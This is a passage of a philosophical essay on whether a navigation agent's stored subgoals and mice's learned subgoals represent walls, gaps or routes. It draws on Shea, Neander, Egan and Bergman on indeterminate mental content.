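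Even a mouse that can recognise its mistake may have little reason to correct it. Suppose the mouse starts 40 cm behind the middle of where a 50 cm wall used to be, and the shelter is 40 cm in front of it. The direct route is 80 cm, and the route past where the wall's edge used to be is about 94 cm, or 18% longer. The mouse reaches safety either way, so its continuing to take the detour is weak evidence that it cannot detect the error.

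### Degrees of accuracy

So far, each description has been either true or false. Bielecka and Miłkowski suggest that accuracy can also come in degrees. On their account, a representation that resembles its target more closely tends to make action more successful, but a more detailed one also takes more resources to store and use.

The distance between a single subgoal's stored cell and the real doorway is a poor predictor of whether the agent succeeds. When the stored cell is one cell off, the agent still crosses in the usual 8 moves if that cell is just beyond the doorway, but gets stuck if it is the bottom cell of the wall.

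An ordered list of subgoals can also be partly right about their order. In the four rooms, the right order is A, B, C. The list A, C, B puts two of the three pairs in the right order and C, B, A puts none, so the first list is more accurate, but the agent fails with either. The taxi network is the reverse case, because it gives valid directions even though its underlying map is incoherent.

Degrees of accuracy suit the map agent better, because we can count how many of its 21 marks are correct. Removing the wall makes two marks wrong, and so does moving the doorway to the bottom row, so the grid is 90% accurate in both cases. The map agent wastes two moves if the wall is gone, but follows its route into a solid cell if the doorway has moved. A representation's accuracy therefore doesn't determine how much its errors matter, which depends on what the agent is trying to do.

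## Whether the content of a subgoal can be stated

Suppose that a subgoal does represent something and can be wrong about it. A critic can still ask what it represents. The subgoal agent stores row 2, column 4, and at least five contents fit that entry:

- There is a wall here (solid cells stand next to the stored cell).
- There is a gap here (the agent can pass through the stored cell).
- Routes through here are short (a shortest route to the goal uses the stored cell).
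- The goal lies beyond here (it is on the far side of the stored cell from the start).
- Go here.

In the original rooms, the first four are all true and the agent carries out the fifth on every trip, so we can't tell from its ordinary trips which of the five the entry means. The critic concludes that if nobody can say what a subgoal represents, we have no reason to think it represents anything in particular.

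### What a frog snaps at

Philosophers have argued about this problem for decades, usually with the example of a frog whose eye cells fire in response to small dark moving things. These are normally flies, but the frog will also snap at an inedible pellet. The firing could represent a fly, food, or a small dark moving thing. Snapping at a pellet is a mistake if the firing represents a fly or food, but not if it represents a small dark moving thing.

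The *disjunction problem* arises if a state represents whatever causes it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains, anything that triggered the state by mistake would then become part of its content. The frog's cells would represent "fly or pellet", and the frog could never be wrong. Looking for the best correlation doesn't help, because Shea points out that a state R always makes "A or B" at least as probable as A alone:

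P(A or B | R) ≥ P(A | R).

One agent learns the doorway's row correctly nine times in ten. When it has stored row 2 (the middle row), the probability that the doorway is in that row is 90%, that it is in the middle or bottom row 95%, and that it is in any of the three rows 100%. If the stored entry represented whatever it made most probable, it would represent only that the doorway is in one of the three rows.

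Stating the content also requires choosing between near and far causes. The frog's cells fire after light from the fly reaches its eye, so they could represent a pattern of light rather than the fly. Dretske gives the example of a sea bacterium whose tiny internal magnets point it towards magnetic north, which leads it down to mud that contains little oxygen. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, the bacterium may swim up to its death. The magnets misrepresent its surroundings in this case if their function is to indicate such mud rather than the local magnetic north.

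A wall affects a learned subgoal indirectly. It blocks some runs, which changes the agent's tally of visited cells, and the tally produces the subgoal's entry. The entry could represent the doorway, or only that successful runs had this cell in common. Dretske once suggested that a state represents the distant cause if the creature can keep learning new ways to detect it, because then the state can't be said to represent a fixed list of near causes instead. By this standard, the entry might represent the doorway if the agent could also learn to find doorways by sight or from advice. The philosopher Barry Loewer objected that a creature stops learning when it dies, so the list of near causes is eventually complete.

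The remaining difficulty is that some descriptions have always applied together. Jerry Fodor argued that if every small dark moving thing that frogs caught in the past was also a fly, natural selection can't determine whether the frog's cells represent flies or small dark moving things. Similarly, every time the subgoal agent succeeded, it had gone through a cell that was a gap, was beside a wall, was on a shortest route and came before the goal. Since the reward always came with all four, it doesn't seem to determine which of them the subgoal represents.

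### Looking for the cause of success

Shea answers Fodor by pointing out that selection is a causal process, and that properties that always occur together can have different effects. For example, a fly's being small and dark does nothing to feed a frog. In the two rooms, the agent gets across because the stored cell is open, not because there is wall next to it. If the agent learned from rewards for arriving, this counts against "there is a wall here" as the subgoal's content. If it learned from rewards for short trips, the shortness of the route also helped earn them, so "routes through here are short" remains a candidate.

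Shea also expects inner states that affect the system's next action differently to have different contents. If the content were "there is a doorway somewhere", then "row 1", "row 2" and "row 3" would all share it, although each sends the agent to a different cell. Near causes are poor candidates for the content because an explanation that starts from the tally also needs the fact that cells shared by successful runs tend to be open.

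Egan (2020), in *Content is pragmatic*, argues that a scientific account of content can't use this preference for the most direct explanation to settle what the frog represents, because the preference comes from theorists. Flies, small dark moving things and nutritious flying objects all make the frog's cells fire, and all three causal links are objective. The link with nutritious objects gives the most direct explanation only because Shea has already described the frog's task as getting nutrients.

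Shea replies that explanatory relations are objective and that other sciences assume this too. The two-room example partly supports him. The agent stops crossing if we block the doorway and leave its tally alone, but it crosses as before if we erase the tally and leave the entry and the doorway alone. So whether the state of the doorway or the state of the tally matters for the next trip is not a question of taste. But the experiment cannot distinguish between descriptions that are true in the same cases, such as "open cell" and "way through". Egan can also accept both results and still deny that either state is the entry's content.

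### Looking at what the senses respond to

Neander (2015), in *Why I'm not a Content Pragmatist*, argues that certain cells in a toad's brain represent something worm-like, not food. These cells fire rapidly when something long moves in the direction of its length, as a worm does. On this view, a toad that hunts a strip of cardboard moving lengthwise represents the cardboard correctly. If brain damage makes the cells fire for a stunned cricket moving sideways, the toad misrepresents the cricket, even though it is food.

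Neander's reason is that a theory of vision has to explain how the toad extracts information from the light on its retinas. The toad can see a thing's shape and movement, but not that it is nutritious. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Neander holds that a perceptual state represents C if selection favoured the system for producing that state in response to C. Under a second rule, the state represents the worm-like thing rather than the light, because the toad's visual system responds to the light as a means of responding to the thing.

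A review of Neander's book *A Mark of the Mental* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews contrasts two ways to state the content of a frog's perceptual state. Theorists who look at what uses the state read it as "This is food", while those who look at what produces it read it as "This is a small dark moving thing".

These approaches can disagree about whether the mice that ran to a missing edge had a false subgoal. A theory like Neander's might take the subgoal to represent an edge, because a mouse's senses respond to the place where a wall ends. Shea's approach suggests that the subgoal represents a place from which the mouse can reach the shelter. However, Neander's account is about perception, and applying it to a memory requires further argument.

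Shea and Neander also disagree about subgoals that an agent inherits. The philosopher Paul Pietroski imagined creatures called kimus, which are attracted uphill by the red of a low sun. This keeps them away from predators that hunt in the valleys, though kimus cannot recognise predators. Shea holds that the state that sends a simple kimu uphill represents the direction without predators, while Neander holds that it represents red.

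An agent born with the doorway's coordinates is an even harder case for Neander, because no agent in its lineage acquired the entry by detecting a doorway. Selection removed agents with other targets, so it is hard to see what the entry would be a response to on Neander's account. Shea can still say that the entry represents a way through, because he requires it to correlate with the doorway but does not require a causal link from the doorway to the entry.

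Shea objects that if a state represents only what an animal can detect, its content explains the animal's failures poorly. A toad does badly in a place full of small dark pellets, yet the content "small dark thing" is correct every time the toad snaps at a pellet. Buckner, in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, finds that theories that base content on an agent's history persistently face a similar difficulty in giving states determinate contents while also leaving room for error.

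Neander, like Millikan, allows that a single state can both describe and direct. The toad's cells represent what it sees and also make it turn towards it, and the toad can be right about the worm and still turn badly. So the stored doorway can mean both "there is a gap here" and "go here".

### Accepting coarse content

Shea leaves open whether the frog's cells represent a fly or a flying nutritious object, and uses the word "flyish" to cover both. Either the state has several closely related contents, or it has one that English is too precise to express. A similar word for the stored doorway would have to cover "open cell", "way through" and "doorway".

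Bergman (2024) develops this reply in *Living with semantic indeterminacy*. A theory leaves a state's content indeterminate if the state meets the theory's conditions for more than one content. Bergman calls the set of those contents the state's *indeterminacy profile*. Indeterminate content is still constrained. The profile of the stored doorway might contain the three contents above, but it would exclude the colour of the wall.

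Bergman judges such theories by the same standards as any theory of content. They should fit the contents people actually attribute, and they should let content serve its usual purposes, including distinguishing correct representations from incorrect ones and making sense of behaviour.

In some situations, the profile is enough to settle whether the entry is accurate. If someone moves the doorway to the bottom row, all three contents are false of the old cell, so the entry is wrong whichever one it has. But if someone removes the wall, "open cell" is still true of the cell while "doorway" is false, because a doorway needs a wall around it. In that case, there is no answer to whether the entry is accurate. The same may be true for the mice at the missing edge.

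The meaning of a vague word can be unsettled in some cases and clear in others. Nobody can say exactly how much hair a man must lose to be bald, but some men clearly are. Bergman concludes that vagueness is probably a different phenomenon, so the comparison shows only that words can be useful without being precise. Coarse content also becomes much less useful if the candidates differ greatly. A profile that included both "there is a wall here" and "there is a gap here" would not settle whether the entry is about an obstacle or the way past it.

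### Content as a gloss

Egan thinks that nothing further in the agent fixes the content. Egan's example in *How to Think about Mental Content* is a model of how people reach for objects, in which the brain subtracts the hand's location from the target's to find how far the hand has to move. A sailor who knows where a ship and some buried treasure lie relative to the home port could use the same subtraction to set a course.

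The subgoal agent also subtracts its position from its target. At the start of its trip, it computes

(2, 4) − (1, 1) = (1, 3),

which means one row down and three columns across. The sum would be the same in a building without walls. To explain why it gets the agent across these rooms, we have to add that row 2, column 4 is open. We now have an explanation of the crossing, and no part of it mentions that the entry represents a doorway.

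Egan's *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation* summarises a 2025 book that extends this view to mental states in general. Egan claims that treating a state as a representation does not require a special relation between the state and what it is about, that the same state could have had a different content or none, and that people attribute content for some purpose, such as sorting an agent's runs into accurate ones and mistakes. Egan calls such an attribution a *gloss*. Orlandi's *Frances Egan’s Deflating Mental Representation* (2026) presents the view as an alternative to both realism and fictionalism about representation.

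In a reply to a reader of the précis, Egan says that the content a theorist assigns to a frog's internal state can depend on what the theorist wants to explain. The theorist might choose "fly" to explain the frog's place in its habitat, "food" to explain how it survives, and "small dark moving thing" to explain how it catches prey. Similarly, someone studying how the subgoal agent copes with obstacles might read its entry as "wall", while an engineer repairing its steering might read it as "go here".

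A researcher's purpose can also shape what a probe finds. Suppose the doorway is equally likely to be in any row, and the agent always learns and stores the correct row. A researcher trains three probes on the stored row. The first predicts the doorway's row, the second predicts whether the bottom cell of the fourth column is solid, and the third predicts whether the shortest route takes 6, 8 or 10 moves. All three are always right, so the choice of labels determines whether the researcher reports a gap, a wall or a route.

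Neander thinks some purposes for describing an animal's environment are irrelevant to what the animal represents. An ecologist can call a cricket the toad's prey without supposing that the toad represents it as prey. Similarly, an architect can call row 2, column 4 a gap in a wall without implying that the agent represents it as one. Only the purpose of explaining what the agent itself can do should guide how we state the content of its subgoals.

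Neander also objects that purposes themselves have content, as when a scientist aims to explain vision rather than the flight of geese. If a state's content depends on a theorist's aims, we need to know what gives those aims their content. One could answer by limiting Egan's view to simple states inside an agent and giving another account of people's thoughts. But that would contradict the book's précis, which says that attributing content to mental states is always a matter of purpose.

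Egan treats the vehicles as real but takes a pragmatic view of their content. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, call these two positions "uneasy bedfellows". We could count the subgoal agent's stored row and column as one vehicle or two, and we might decide by asking what they stand for. Egan could reply that we can decide by looking at how the agent uses them in its subtraction.

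### Moving one thing at a time

Some of the five contents make different predictions when the rooms change. Suppose an agent compares its subgoal with what it sees and drops any entry it finds to be false. Once it has learned the doorway, we make one of three changes and let it see the result before its next trip:

- *Gap moved*: we fill the doorway and open the bottom cell of the wall.
- *Wall's body moved*: we move the two solid cells to the end of the bottom row on the right, which leaves the stored cell open and clears the top row.
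- *Goal moved*: we put the goal in the bottom left cell, two moves from the start.

The table shows whether the agent should keep its entry if the entry has each content.

| What the subgoal means | Gap moved | Wall's body moved | Goal moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is a wall here | Keep | Drop | Keep |
| There is a gap here | Drop | Keep | Keep |
| Routes through here are short | Drop | Drop | Drop |
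| The goal lies beyond here | Keep | Keep | Drop |
| Go here | Keep | Keep | Keep |

"Go here" is an instruction and can't be false, so seeing a change gives the agent no reason to drop it. The five rows all differ, so the agent's behaviour can in principle show which one is right.

Combinations are harder to separate. An agent that drops its entry in all three cases might represent that routes through the cell are short, or it might represent the wall, the gap and the goal's position together. We could tell these apart by opening only the top cell of the wall. The route through the doorway would no longer be the shortest, but the doorway would still be open, with a solid cell below it and the goal beyond it.

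The test also requires an agent that corrects its entries, but the subgoal agent doesn't correct its own. After the first two changes, it keeps its entry and still heads for the stored cell. After the third, it goes straight to the goal, because it stores subgoals by trip and has no entry for the new one. This matches the row for "the goal lies beyond here", but the agent has never compared the goal's position with the doorway's.

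The mouse experiments match the middle column, because removing the wall opened the direct route but left the place at its old edge clear. The mice often kept running to that place, even after crossing the gap. If mice correct false subgoals, this is evidence against the contents "there is a wall here" and "routes through here are short", and is consistent with the other three. The evidence is weak, though, because a mouse might correct its subgoals slowly.

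The test in which mice explored the wall with no shelter comes close to filling the last column, but it shows only that a mouse needs a goal to learn the subgoal, not what a mouse does when a familiar goal moves. To fill that column, researchers could let mice learn the subgoal and then move the shelter to the threatened side of the platform. To fill the first column, they could slide the wall sideways so that it blocks the place where its edge used to be.

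### Whether explicit maps escape

The same questions apply to the map agent's marks. Its mark on the top cell of the fourth column could mean that the cell contains wall, that the agent can't pass, or that it should not step there. If a builder replaced the wall with a pit of the same shape, which the agent also couldn't cross, the agent would find the same routes as before. Its mark would then be false if it meant "wall" and true if it meant "impassable", but nothing the agent does with the mark determines which it means.

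Shea finds similar ambiguities in the rat's place cells. The cells could represent absolute locations or locations relative to landmarks, and the connections between them could represent absolute or relative distances. If someone moved our two rooms a metre to the east overnight, a map of absolute locations would be wrong everywhere, while a map of relative locations would still be right.

The place cells may not even form a map. In a reply to his reviewers, Shea discusses three systems that the philosopher Elisabeth Camp describes. One keeps a list of pairs of neighbouring places, another tries out separate chains of places, and the third links all the places in a single structure. Shea agrees that only the third should be called a "cognitive map", and says that much of the evidence he had cited also fits the first.

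The same problem arises with words. The philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a translator who hears people say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit appears. Quine argued that no amount of watching them could establish whether the word means a rabbit or an undetached part of one.

Still, a map usually has fewer possible readings than a single subgoal. The map agent uses the same marks on every trip, so a mark can't mean only that a cell is a bad choice on the way to one goal. The readings of different parts also have to fit together. If the agent registers its own position relative to the top left corner, its marks must be relative to that corner too, or its routes will lead to the wrong cells. Shea expects content to become more definite as a system gains parts that work together in this way.

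The objection therefore can't count against subgoals alone. Anyone who thinks a state without exact content represents nothing would have to conclude that the map agent's marks represent nothing either. Someone who accepts coarse content in maps can still object that a subgoal's content is coarser, and this is fair when an agent uses the subgoal for a single trip. But using the subgoal for other tasks as well, such as fitting a door, would make its content more exact, since a door needs a gap with wall on both sides.
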